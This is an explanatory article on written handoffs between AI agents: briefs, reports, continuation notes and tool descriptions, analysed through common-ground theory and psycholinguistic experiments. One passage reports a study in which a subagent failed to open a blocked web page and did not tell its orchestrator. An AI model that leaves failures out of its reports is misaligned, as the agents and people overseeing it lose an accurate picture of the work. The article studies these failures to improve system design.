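# Instruction handoffs between AI agents that lack shared context

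## What a handoff is and what the receiving agent cannot see

A handoff is a written message in which one AI agent gives another a task, a result or the means to do a task. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools, reads what they return and chooses its next step until it has completed its task. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and maintain business records, and many of these systems now divide one job among several agents, which pass the work along in ordinary prose. The receiving agent usually has not seen the conversation, files and results that the writer had. A sentence that was clear to the writer can therefore confuse the reader, or seem clear but be misunderstood.

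### Agents, contexts and tool calls

A language model responds to the text it is given, which engineers call its context. The context holds the model's instructions, the messages so far, any notes, and the results of earlier tool calls. Engineers measure its length in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model also has general knowledge from its training, but it knows only what the context contains about the particular job. Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that a new session starts blank.

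*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces a single tool call. A user asks for Apple's third-quarter income in 2025. The software around the model adds the name, description and input format of every available tool to the context, beside the question. The model picks a tool for fetching financial statements and writes a call with Apple's ticker symbol and the type of statement it wants. Because the model can only write text, the software runs the call and adds the returned statements to the context. The model reads them and answers. In a long job this cycle may repeat hundreds of times, and the context grows with every result.

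A tool can also start another agent. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement that coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support. A main agent, also called the lead agent or orchestrator, splits a task and delegates the parts to subagents. Each subagent works in an isolated context, without seeing the orchestrator's conversation. It has its own specialised prompt and a restricted list of tools, and it returns its results to the orchestrator. In the proof-writing system of *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a subagent works only with the instructions, notes, files and model that the orchestrator assigns to it.

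### Why systems keep contexts apart

Length is the most obvious reason. According to Willison's *Subagents*, context limits generally top out at around 1,000,000 tokens, and benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Engineers call the decline at longer lengths "context rot". Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it partly to how models relate every token to every other. Because n tokens produce n² pairs, models capture each relationship less well as n grows. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the rest out of the orchestrator's context.

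Separate contexts also let agents work in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent with several subagents found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step failed. The multi-agent system outperformed the single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. These figures come from the vendor and were measured with Claude 4 models, which newer ones have since replaced. Anthropic thought most coding work was less suited to multiple agents than research.

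Designers also split work between agents so that each can specialise. An agent with more than about twenty tools often struggles to pick the right one, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, and some roles need conflicting instructions. For example, a support agent should be patient and empathetic, while a compliance checker should be rigid.

Sometimes the agents belong to different owners. The A2A protocol, a standard for exchanging tasks between agents, assumes that the other agent is opaque. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the sender cannot see that agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan.

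Within one company's system, keeping the agents' contexts separate is a choice, and some products make it optional. Claude Code can start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation. IBM's *Subagents*, the guide to its coding agent Bob, describes a setting that passes on the conversation history. But copying everything brings back the long context the designers wanted to avoid, and *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adds that irrelevant material can degrade a subagent's work or expose information outside its role. So in most of these systems, the orchestrator has to choose what to pass on.

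### Four kinds of written handoff

A handoff is a message whose reader takes over some of the work. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from communication, which shares information but does not transfer operational responsibility. The reader may act on the text, check it, revise it or build on it. Most written handoffs are one of four kinds.

| Handoff | Writer | Reader | Can the reader ask the writer? |
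|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Orchestrator | Subagent with a fresh context | In some systems, by message; otherwise it must guess, or stop and report |
| Report | Subagent that has finished or stopped | Orchestrator | Often, if the system can resume the subagent |
| Continuation note | Agent whose session or context is ending | Successor that takes over the work | Usually not, though it may be able to inspect files or logs |
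| Tool description | Developer, or an agent that drafts or revises it | Every agent that loads the tool | No, though it can try the tool and read the errors |

The brief matters most because the subagent has so little else. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent that is not a fork starts with its own system prompt (the standing instructions for its role), the orchestrator's delegation message, usually the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the code repository, and any reference material that its definition names. It does not see the conversation or the files that the orchestrator has already read. It also lacks the tool for asking the user questions. Some subagents can message the orchestrator, and the orchestrator can send corrections during the work, but Anthropic's earlier research system allowed neither steering nor coordination once the subagents were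 running. Lead agents in that system at first wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

When a subagent reports back, the orchestrator is the one that hasn't seen the work. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied web-search systems in which the orchestrator received only each subagent's final answer. One subagent, sent to the World Bank's website for growth figures, could not open a page because the site barred robots. It did not report the failure, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that met the same barrier. In Claude Code, the orchestrator can often resume a finished subagent, with its full history, and ask what happened, but a report that omits a failure may give it no reason to ask.

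An agent writes a continuation note when the work will outlast its session or its context. Osmani, borrowing from Anthropic, compares this to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the shift before. Compaction is a special case, in which a model summarises its own long context and carries on from the summary. Anthropic described how this works in Claude Code: the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Even when the writer and reader are the same model with the same instructions and tools, the reader loses whatever the summary left out and cannot ask the writer about it.

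A tool description differs from other handoffs because its author writes it before any particular task exists, for readers the author will never meet. It is still a handoff because it gives the receiving agent the means to do the work. Hasan and colleagues argue that it is both a specification of what the tool does and an instruction that steers the model's choices. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises tool authors to imagine explaining the tool to a new colleague, spelling out the query formats and niche terms that an insider takes for granted.

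Usage of "handoff" varies outside these four kinds. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for software developers, a handoff means a new agent takes over the conversation and by default sees its full history. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes a handoff from a manager-style arrangement, in which the main agent uses other agents as tools.

### An invented example: "batch B"

Suppose a lead agent has spent an hour cleaning customer records with a user. The agent has started calling some of the records "batch B", and the user has told it not to contact legacy accounts without approval. The lead agent now starts a subagent with a one-line brief: "Finish batch B the same way and send the notices."

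To the orchestrator the line is complete, because its context holds everything the words point to. The subagent, which has only the line, lacks:

- the referent, meaning which records make up batch B;
- the procedure, meaning what "the same way" was and how the orchestrator settled doubtful cases;
- the restriction on contacting legacy accounts;
- the identity of whoever may approve an exception;
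- the test for being finished, which might be clean records, sent notices, or confirmation that the notices arrived.

"Batch B" and "the same way" are information gaps, which are expressions that the reader cannot interpret from anything it has seen. A careful subagent can at least notice them, because they clearly refer to something absent. But the brief does not mention the restriction, so the subagent has no reason to ask about it. "Send the notices" reads as permission to send all of them, and a subagent that worked out every unclear term could still write to a legacy customer. That probably makes the omission more dangerous than the obscure label.

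The user imposed a binding restriction, a condition that forbids an action until someone meets a named requirement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests the same pattern in controlled experiments. A reviewer with the full record identifies what blocks a request, such as a missing approval. A generator then writes a handoff, and a separate executor chooses an action without access to the full policy record or the hidden approval state. Under the study's baseline rules, the executor should take a permitted fallback if the handoff states an explicit blocker or a duty to check for approval, but a caveat does not stop the action. So adding "some legacy accounts may need care" to the brief would, under those rules, mention the user's restriction but leave the subagent free to send.

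Permission checks in the software help with part of this. In Claude Code, a message from another agent does not count as the user's approval for a pending permission prompt, and a subagent's report arrives under a header stating that approval claims inside it carry no authority from the user. But these prompts concern tool calls, so a user who lets the subagent send email has not necessarily checked which recipients are legacy accounts.

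### Three sources of mismatch

Most of what is missing from the batch B brief is private context, the part of one agent's context that the other party has not seen. Builders know about the problem. In the Cursor forum thread *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, a reply quotes Cursor's instruction to its orchestrators that the subagent "does not have access to the user's message or prior assistant steps". The orchestrator and its reader lack what linguists call common ground, the things both parties take for granted, so the orchestrator has to write for a reader who has not seen its context.

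Differences in standing instructions and tools can cause trouble even when the brief includes every relevant fact. A Claude Code subagent normally has its own system prompt and fewer tools, and the built-in agents for exploring code and planning skip most of the project's instruction files. Anthropic therefore advises restating any rule the subagent must follow, such as an order to ignore a certain directory. If the lead agent cleaned its records with a database tool the subagent lacks, the subagent cannot clean its own "the same way", even if it understands what that means. A brief can also conflict with the subagent's standing instructions. In the Cursor thread, a team complained that its orchestrator kept writing briefs that overrode the subagents' existing rules for style and documentation.

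The agents may also differ in background knowledge from training, since an orchestrator and its subagent need not be the same model. IBM runs its exploring subagent on a lighter model, and the four models that Stojanovska and colleagues tested had reported knowledge cutoffs ranging from June 2024 to July 2025. Each of their runs used the same model for the orchestrator and the subagents, but outdated knowledge still caused problems because only the subagents could search the web. In one run, the orchestrator was asked for the release year of the book *The Calamity Club*, which was newer than its training data. It assumed the title was a film and briefed the subagent to look for one. In another run, a subagent correctly dated the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator dismissed the answer because it believed the year was 2022.

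These sources need different remedies. OpenAI's handoffs pass on the history, which removes most of the private context, but the new agent can still have different instructions and tools. A Claude Code fork starts with the same history, system prompt, tools and model as its parent, so it has none of the three mismatches at that point. Neither method helps when the agents have different owners or the original context no longer exists.

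### Misreading, missing skill and missing knowledge

A handoff can produce a bad result even when the reader understood it. Suppose the subagent receives a full account of batch B and understands the task, but still merges the wrong duplicates because it lacks the skill. A clearer brief would not have helped. Or suppose the user never said who may approve contact with legacy accounts, and the orchestrator never asked. The orchestrator can't name the approver in its brief, so it can only say that the approver is unknown and that notices to those accounts must wait. Strictly speaking, a misreading occurs only when the writer had the information, the reader could have used it, and the brief failed to convey it.

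Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. It uses 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, each short enough to state in 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without a note and in 95.8% with a note by the world's designer. Liu admitted only worlds that passed roughly this test, so the design guarantees the contrast. The contrast still serves as a control that rules out missing skill, so when an agent fails with another agent's note, the note is at fault. Because the rules form a known list of facts, Liu can also grade a note fact by fact, separating what it omits from what it gets wrong.

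Liu observes that on real tasks, nobody can see what the writer knew. For example, a log may show that a subagent wrote to a legacy customer after reading a brief that contained no restriction. An investigator needs the orchestrator's own context to tell whether it left the restriction out or never had it. If compaction has replaced that context and nobody kept the original log, the investigator may be unable to find out.

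## The theory of common ground and what written instructions lack

When the lead agent wrote "Finish batch B the same way and send the notices", it assumed its reader knew which records it meant. Philosophers of language call this presupposing. Their theory came from studying human conversation, decades before language models, but it shows how a sentence can be clear to its writer and fail for its reader. It also explains why two people talking seldom get stuck on a phrase like "batch B", and why a written brief lacks most of the means they use to avoid getting stuck.

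### Common ground and the context set

According to Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002), to presuppose something is to treat it as background and suppose that the other participants do the same. A proposition is common ground in a group if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. The definition begins with acceptance because people can work from an assumption they don't believe.

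Common ground is more than shared information. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men have the information, but neither knows that the other has it. If she sends them one joint email instead, her visit becomes common ground between them.

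Stalnaker represents common ground as a context set, the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might be) that the participants have not ruled out. When they accept an assertion, they eliminate the worlds where it is false. After an hour's work, the lead agent and the user have narrowed their set until "batch B" refers to the same records in every remaining world. The subagent has only the brief, so its set still includes worlds where batch B is last month's imports and worlds where it is the records that failed a check.

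Listeners can often fill such a gap themselves. If Alice tells Bob that she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob didn't know she had a sister, he adds the sister to the common ground, since Alice would know. Stalnaker and other philosophers call this accommodation. A subagent can likewise work out from the brief that a batch B exists. But while Bob doesn't need to know who the sister is to follow Alice, the subagent can't clean batch B until it knows which records belong to it.

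Each participant has only their own view of what the common ground is. Stalnaker calls a context defective when those views differ, and he notes that all the participants may miss the difference. Sometimes one of them catches it. If Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, Bob can tell both that she is mistaken and whom she means, because the man is in front of him.

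### The regress of "I know that you know"

*Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) uses an example to show why the definition needs the words "and so on" and can't stop at a shorter list. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night.

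If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film, so Ann must know that Bob knows about the change. Now suppose Bob has read the late edition and circled the correction, and Ann has seen his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. Ann knows that Bob knows the right film, but he will still probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she is relying on the morning paper. Ann therefore also needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall construct two more versions and give a method for constructing others indefinitely, since each level of knowledge can hold while the next one fails.

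This produces a paradox, because Ann would have to check infinitely many conditions, yet people choose phrases like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" in seconds. Clark and Marshall think people occasionally check only the first few levels, but doubt that this is normal. People can easily lose track of anything beyond the fourth level, they write, and young children often use such phrases correctly years before they can reason about what one person thinks another person thinks.

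Their preferred answer comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) gave the first full philosophical analysis of what he called common knowledge. Ann and Bob sit facing each other with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. That one situation supports every level at once. In Clark and Marshall's version of Lewis's scheme, two people mutually know a fact p if some state of affairs G meets three conditions:

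1. Both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both that p.

Ann can then look for a suitable G instead of checking levels. Clark and Marshall call this a copresence heuristic, because the best evidence is an occasion when both people and the thing were openly present together. She still has to assume that Bob is paying attention at the same time as she is and would draw the same conclusions, and she has to assume more when the evidence is weaker.

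People have other grounds besides physical copresence. Something may have come up earlier in the conversation, so after saying "I bought a candle", Ann can speak of "the candle". Or it may be something everyone in a community knows, such as the date of American independence. These grounds also combine. Once Ann has mentioned a candle, she can refer to "the wick", because everybody knows that candles have wicks.

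"Batch B" refers to something from an earlier conversation that the subagent was not part of. The orchestrator can still rely on general knowledge, on standing instructions that both agents have loaded, and on whatever the brief itself introduces. It can also give the location of a file, which is much like pointing at a candle that Bob hasn't yet looked at. Clark and Marshall add that in such cases the listener must be able to find the object, so the subagent needs permission to open the file, and the file must not have changed in the meantime.

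### How people ground what they say

Common ground comes from copresence, but people also add to it as they talk, checking that each addition has been understood. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this process grounding and divide it into two phases. In the presentation phase, a speaker offers an utterance for the partner to consider. In the acceptance phase, the partner gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker registers that evidence.

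In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan's first sentence had not yet succeeded in asking her anything. A listener may not notice an utterance, may notice it without hearing it correctly, may hear it correctly without understanding it, or may understand what the speaker meant. Barbara seems to have understood the first part of the question but only heard the end, so she checked that part. A software receipt confirming that a subagent has loaded its brief shows, at most, that the subagent has done the equivalent of hearing it correctly.

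Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, not just the absence of complaints. The evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", continued attention, or a next turn that makes sense as a reply. The kind of evidence depends on what has to be understood correctly. In a study of British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time. When a person's identity is in doubt, offering a different description is more useful than repeating the first one. For example, one speaker mentions "that young gentleman from the park", and the other asks whether that is Joe Wright.

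The same distinction applies to agents. A subagent that copies "batch B" into its reply shows only that it received the words. If it replies "the 212 records imported last month, keeping the newest entry of each duplicate", the orchestrator can compare that description with the intended task.

Understanding is never perfect, so people stop working at it once both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan call this the grounding criterion. In reaching it, people try to minimise their collaborative effort, the total work that speaker and listener do between them. Saying something rough and letting the partner help often takes less work than planning a perfect sentence. For the lead agent and the user, "batch B" was an efficient label because either could ask about it at any moment. In a brief to a subagent that can't ask questions, the label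 saves the writer a few words, but the subagent may have no way to work out what it means.

### What the medium of a brief provides

Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have. In their comparison, face-to-face conversation has six of them but lacks reviewability (the recipient can reread the message) and revisability (the sender can edit it before sending). Letters and email have only those two. An agent's brief is much closer to a letter than to a conversation.

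| Property | What it means | A typical brief to a subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both parties share the same surroundings | Usually absent; shared files provide a partial substitute |
| Visibility | Each can see the other | Absent, unless the orchestrator can watch the subagent's activity |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Absent |
| Cotemporality | One receives at about the time the other produces | Roughly present if the subagent starts at once |
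| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at the same time | Usually absent |
| Sequentiality | Turns stay in order | Little use when there is only one turn; later corrections may arrive after the action |
| Reviewability | The reader can go back over the message | Present while the text stays in the reader's context |
| Revisability | The writer can change the message before sending it | Present |

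Because of these differences, grounding takes more effort in some media than in others. In conversation a long pause is awkward, so speakers start before they have finished planning, whereas a letter writer can take all day. But changing speakers takes a lot of effort by letter, and Clark and Brennan observe that people therefore try to do more within each turn. For a brief, this favours putting effort into the first message, where revision is easy.

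A typical brief also has no separate acceptance phase. The subagent reads it and starts work, so the orchestrator's first real evidence of understanding is the finished report. In conversation, a relevant next turn provides that evidence before anyone has acted on a misunderstanding, whereas the report may arrive after the notices have gone out. Systems that let subagents send messages make an earlier check possible.

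### Misreading, stated formally

Stalnaker's defective context can be restated in terms of action. Let act(m, c) be the action that an instruction m picks out in a context c. Call the writer's context w and the reader's context r. The instruction fails when

act(m, w) ≠ act(m, r).

The lead agent and subagent will nearly always have different contexts, but most of the differences do no harm because they don't change what the subagent does. For example, the lead agent may remember a discussion of the user's holiday that the subagent never saw, but the notices will be the same either way.

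The reader's context may also leave several actions open. Suppose batch B could be last month's imports or the records that failed a check. "The same way" could mean keeping the newest entry of each duplicate, keeping the fullest entry, or marking duplicates for a person to review. If we set aside the legacy accounts for now, there are 2 × 3 = 6 readings, and a subagent that chooses at random is right one time in six. Learning which batch is meant raises the chance to one in three, while learning which procedure is meant raises it to one in two, so a subagent that can ask only one question does better to ask about the procedure.

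Real readers don't choose between readings at random, because a file name or a recent date may make one much more likely than the rest. Some readings may also lead to the same action. For example, if the newest entry in every set of duplicates is also the fullest, two of the three procedures give the same result, and the subagent doesn't need to distinguish them.

The brief omits the user's restriction on legacy accounts. If batch B contains such an account, all six readings of the brief lead to a forbidden notice, so counting readings measures only the ambiguity that the reader can see.

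### Why acknowledgements never finish the job

An orchestrator can ask a subagent to confirm its understanding before acting, but the subagent may then be unsure whether its confirmation arrived, and the orchestrator may be unsure whether the subagent knows that it did. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse this regress through the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from computer science.

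Two generals camp on opposite hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. B knows A is waiting for the acknowledgement, so B won't attack without knowing that it arrived. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the exchange has no natural end.

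No finite number of messages is enough to coordinate the attack. With no messages, B never learns of the plan. Suppose that k messages are too few but k + 1 would be enough. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the receiver must also attack whether or not it arrives. The last message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

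Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", but a guaranteed joint attack requires all of the infinitely many levels. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general theorem that when delivery is not guaranteed, communication cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without it. This holds even if every messenger gets through.

Most handoffs need far less than common knowledge. Halpern and Moses arrange a group's knowledge in levels. The lowest level is distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their knowledge. Suppose the orchestrator knows that notices to legacy accounts need approval, and the subagent sees in a record that a certain customer has a legacy account. Neither knows that this customer's notice needs approval, but it follows from what they know together. The brief only has to give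 the subagent the rule. The orchestrator doesn't need to know that the subagent knows that the orchestrator knows the rule.

The generals' problem is so hard because they must attack at the same moment, and an attack by only one of them is ruinous. A handoff can usually avoid both conditions. If the subagent sends nothing to a legacy customer until an approval arrives, a lost approval delays the notice but does not cause a forbidden one to be sent. For agents that must act together, Halpern and Moses define weaker forms of common knowledge, suited to actions that happen eventually or within a fixed period, and show that many practical systems can attain them.

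Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes Don and Michael arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may exchange more messages, and if no answer comes, Don may telephone. They stop checking once they are as sure of the plan as a dinner requires.

How sure the subagent must be before it acts depends on the stakes, and the six readings allow a rough calculation. Again leaving the restriction aside, let L be the harm from any wrong action and q the burden of asking a question, in the same units. Asking about the referent raises the chance of being right by one sixth, which reduces the harm by L/6 on average, so it is worthwhile when L is more than 6q. Asking about the procedure reduces the harm by L/3. Asking both questions in one message reduces it by 5L/6, which justifies the message even when a mistake is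 only slightly worse than asking. The subagent may as well guess if it can undo a wrong merge in seconds, but it should ask before sending a notice, because it can't recall one.

The theorem concerns lost messages, but software inside a single system usually delivers a brief intact. Between agents, the larger doubt is whether the reader understood the brief. The theorem applies to misunderstanding only by analogy, though the practical advice is similar. Having the reader restate the task once can expose a mistake, and each further confirmation probably adds less.

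### Whether the theory needs beliefs

Stalnaker defines common ground by what people believe about one another's beliefs. It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, so his definition may not apply to them. Even among people, philosophers disagree about how much common ground depends on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts accounts based on mental states with accounts based on norms, such as what people are committed to or have reason to believe. Vromen argues in *Reasoning with reasons* that Lewis's theory is about having reason to believe. A person can have reason to believe something without ever thinking it, so it is less of a problem that the theory involves endless levels of reasons to believe things about what others have reason to believe.

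Halpern and Moses define knowledge for computer processors, without referring to minds. A processor's view of the system depends on its local history, which consists of its starting state and the messages it has sent and received. The processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that would give it the same view. This definition fits a subagent well, with its training and standing instructions as the starting state and its context as the rest of the history. An information gap is then an expression that stands for different things in situations the reader can't tell apart. "Batch B" is an information gap because the brief would look identical whichever set of records the orchestrator meant.

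The definition can overstate what a language model knows, because it counts everything that follows from a processor's view as known. A model may overlook a sentence in the middle of a long context or fail to draw an obvious conclusion, so a subagent may not use a fact even when it is in the brief.

Diagnosing a misreading therefore requires only two contexts and two actions. Writing a good brief is harder, because the orchestrator has to write for a reader whose context differs from its own. It could do this without any beliefs about the reader, for example by expanding every label coined during the job. That rule would have clarified "batch B", but it would also have given needless detail to a fork that had seen the whole conversation, and it would not have helped a subagent that lacked the database tool. An orchestrator that tracks its reader should write differently in each of these cases,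 and researchers can measure that difference in models, as they have done with human speakers, without first deciding what a belief is.

Some written communication may work with no common ground at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an anonymous pamphlet, whose author and reader know nothing about each other and so can hardly have beliefs about each other's beliefs. Someone writing a tool description is in nearly the same position. Yet anyone can follow "Pedro owns a donkey. He beats it" without knowing who Pedro is or who wrote the sentences, and the encyclopedia leaves open how readers manage it. The first sentence introduces Pedro and the donkey, so the pronouns in the second have something to refer to. A brief can do the same by listing the records in batch B before telling the subagent to clean them.

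## Experiments with people who give and follow instructions

In conversation, two people usually settle on a label like "batch B" together. Psychologists have measured how much work this takes and what goes wrong when one of them can't take part.

### How two people settle on a label

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on either side of an opaque screen. Each had a copy of the same 12 cards, which showed tangram figures (abstract silhouettes built from seven simple shapes). One student, the director, had the cards in a set order. The other, the matcher, had to put their own cards into the same order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times each, with a new order every time.

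Tangram figures have no common names. On the first trial, one director described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By the fourth trial, the director called it just "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

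| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher accepted the director's first description as it stood | 18% | 55% | 75% | 80% | 88% | 84% |
| Matcher asked for more description | 36% | 12% | 8% | 3% | 1% | 3% |

Elimination explains some of the reduction in words, since the last card on the table needs hardly any description. On the first trial, directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive position. By the sixth trial the drop was only 0.4 words per position, though elimination should have helped just as much then. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that the pairs had come to rely on descriptions they had already accepted. They also cite a 1964 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could reply.

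Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argued against what they called the literary model, in which speakers refer to things as if they were writing to distant readers. An orchestrator writing a brief does have a distant reader. On the first trial, matchers asked for more description in over a third of placements, and a reader who couldn't ask would have had to guess. Writing "Batch B" in a brief is like giving a description from the sixth trial to someone who missed the first five.

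People seem to know that such labels belong to particular partners. In one example from *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), a pair needed 54 words to identify a figure on the first trial and four on the sixth. Directors who then move to a partner who has not heard the labels tend to go back to longer descriptions. *From partners to populations* (2021) lists among the standard findings of such experiments that a label agreed with one partner does not necessarily carry over to another.

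General practice at the task does not explain all of the improvement. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 163 pairs played a similar game, and matchers' choices sped up significantly more for recurring figures than for figures that only appeared late in the session. According to the title, the pairs' agreements also helped with figures they had never discussed. This gives some reason to think a few worked examples could help a reader with new cases, although these pairs had worked through the examples together.

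### Hearing every word without taking part

Schober and Clark (1989), in *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers*, added a third person to the tangram task. This overhearer listened to the director and matcher and tried to arrange the same figures, but could not speak. In one version the overhearer heard a tape, and in another all three sat in the same room. In both versions, overhearers had significantly more difficulty than matchers, though they heard the same words.

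The overhearers did worse than the matchers, which suggests that understanding a description takes more than decoding it. A director moves on once the matcher has understood, even if the overhearer hasn't. Suppose the matcher sees an ice skater at once and says so, while the overhearer sees a waiter carrying a tray. The director then has no reason to say more, and the overhearer can't ask for clarification.

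An agent that receives a transcript is in much the same position as an overhearer. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) counts people who listen later as overhearers, and gives the example of a minute-taker who has no opportunity to interfere. An agent that takes over a conversation with its full history gets every word, but each explanation ended when somebody else was satisfied. It may be able to ask the user something now, but it could not ask while the user and the earlier agent were settling what "the same way" meant. A subagent with a one-line brief has even less information.

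The parallel between human overhearers and AI agents isn't exact. A person who is still looking for one figure may miss the description of the next, whereas a model can reread the text. Memory also matters less for a model. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, overhearers recalled less of a conversation after a short delay than the participants did, and were worse at remembering who had said what. A transcript with labelled speakers avoids both problems for as long as it stays in the agent's context, but it can't supply the explanation that an overhearer would have asked for.

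*Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* recounts work by Fox Tree, who found that overhearers understood descriptions of abstract shapes better from a dialogue than from a monologue. A follow-up found that the dialogues helped because they offered more than one way of seeing the same shape. A writer working alone can also describe the same thing in two ways. For example, "the 212 records imported last month, the ones with no postcode" gives a reader two chances to find the right batch, and a chance to notice if the two descriptions don't match.

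### Overestimating what the reader will get

For her 1990 dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton tested how well people predict a listener's success. Some participants tapped the rhythms of well-known songs, and others tried to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of them, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120 (2.5%). The tappers could hear the tune in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only the taps.

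Tapping removes the melody, so we can learn little about written English from the 2.5% of songs that listeners recognized. The gap between that figure and the 50% that tappers predicted is more useful, because it shows that the tappers' confidence was a very poor guide to whether listeners would understand them. Similarly, the phrase "batch B" may seem clear to its writer, who knows which batch it refers to, even if the reader can't tell.

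Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber named this kind of error in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). Participants who knew a set of companies' actual earnings estimated what people without those figures had forecast. Their estimates were biased towards the actual earnings, even though participants had an incentive to ignore them. When participants traded in an experimental market, the bias fell by about half.

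These participants knew that the other group lacked the figures, so reminding a writer that the reader has not seen the conversation may not be enough. A more reliable check is to show the text to someone who has not seen the conversation and find out how they interpret it.

### Do speakers start from their own view?

Psychologists disagree about how these errors arise. Herbert Clark and his colleagues hold that speakers choose their words for a particular listener, which they call audience design. In *Audience design in meaning and reference*, Clark and Murphy (1982) give the example of a wife who tells her husband "The door is open." They argue that a theory based only on the words and the available doors cannot explain how he knows which door she means, because she chose the phrase for him.

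Boaz Keysar thinks speakers start from what they themselves know. In an experiment that Horton and Keysar published in 1996, described in the University of Edinburgh's online *Pragmatics* course, a speaker described a triangle while also seeing a smaller one. Sometimes the listener could see both triangles, and sometimes only the one the speaker was describing. Calling it "the big triangle" makes sense only if the listener can see the small one. Speakers with unlimited time said "big" only when the listener could see both triangles. Speakers under time pressure did not adjust their words to what the listener could see. Horton and Keysar proposed that people plan a sentence from their own viewpoint, then correct it for the listener if they have enough time and attention.

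Effort alone doesn't solve the problem. In a 2012 study by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, speakers could earn points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The reward made them more likely to reveal it by saying "big".

Clark's side could point to many experiments in which speakers suited their words to their listeners. Keysar (1997), in *Unconfounding Common Ground*, replied that psychologists needed stricter rules of evidence. A speaker also privately knows everything they share with a listener, so a speaker who thinks only of their own knowledge will often seem considerate by accident. An experiment can separate the two explanations only where the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. In Barr and Keysar (2002), pairs agreed on names for some objects, and then a new speaker used the same names. Listeners looked at the objects about as quickly as before, which is hard to explain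 if they store each name as an agreement with one partner.

Clark and Krych (2004) objected that accounts like Horton and Keysar's leave out the listener's role in speaking. In their experiment, a director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models. Some directors could see the builder's workspace, some could not, and others recorded their instructions on tape. Pairs were much slower when the director couldn't see the workspace, and builders who worked from a tape made many more errors. When directors could watch, they often changed a sentence halfway through in response to something the builder did.

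A later account holds that each side is partly right. People sometimes stop to work out what a listener knows, like the caller in one recorded conversation who says, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy." More often, according to this account, the relevant memories come to mind without effort, because seeing a friend reminds people of what they have done together.

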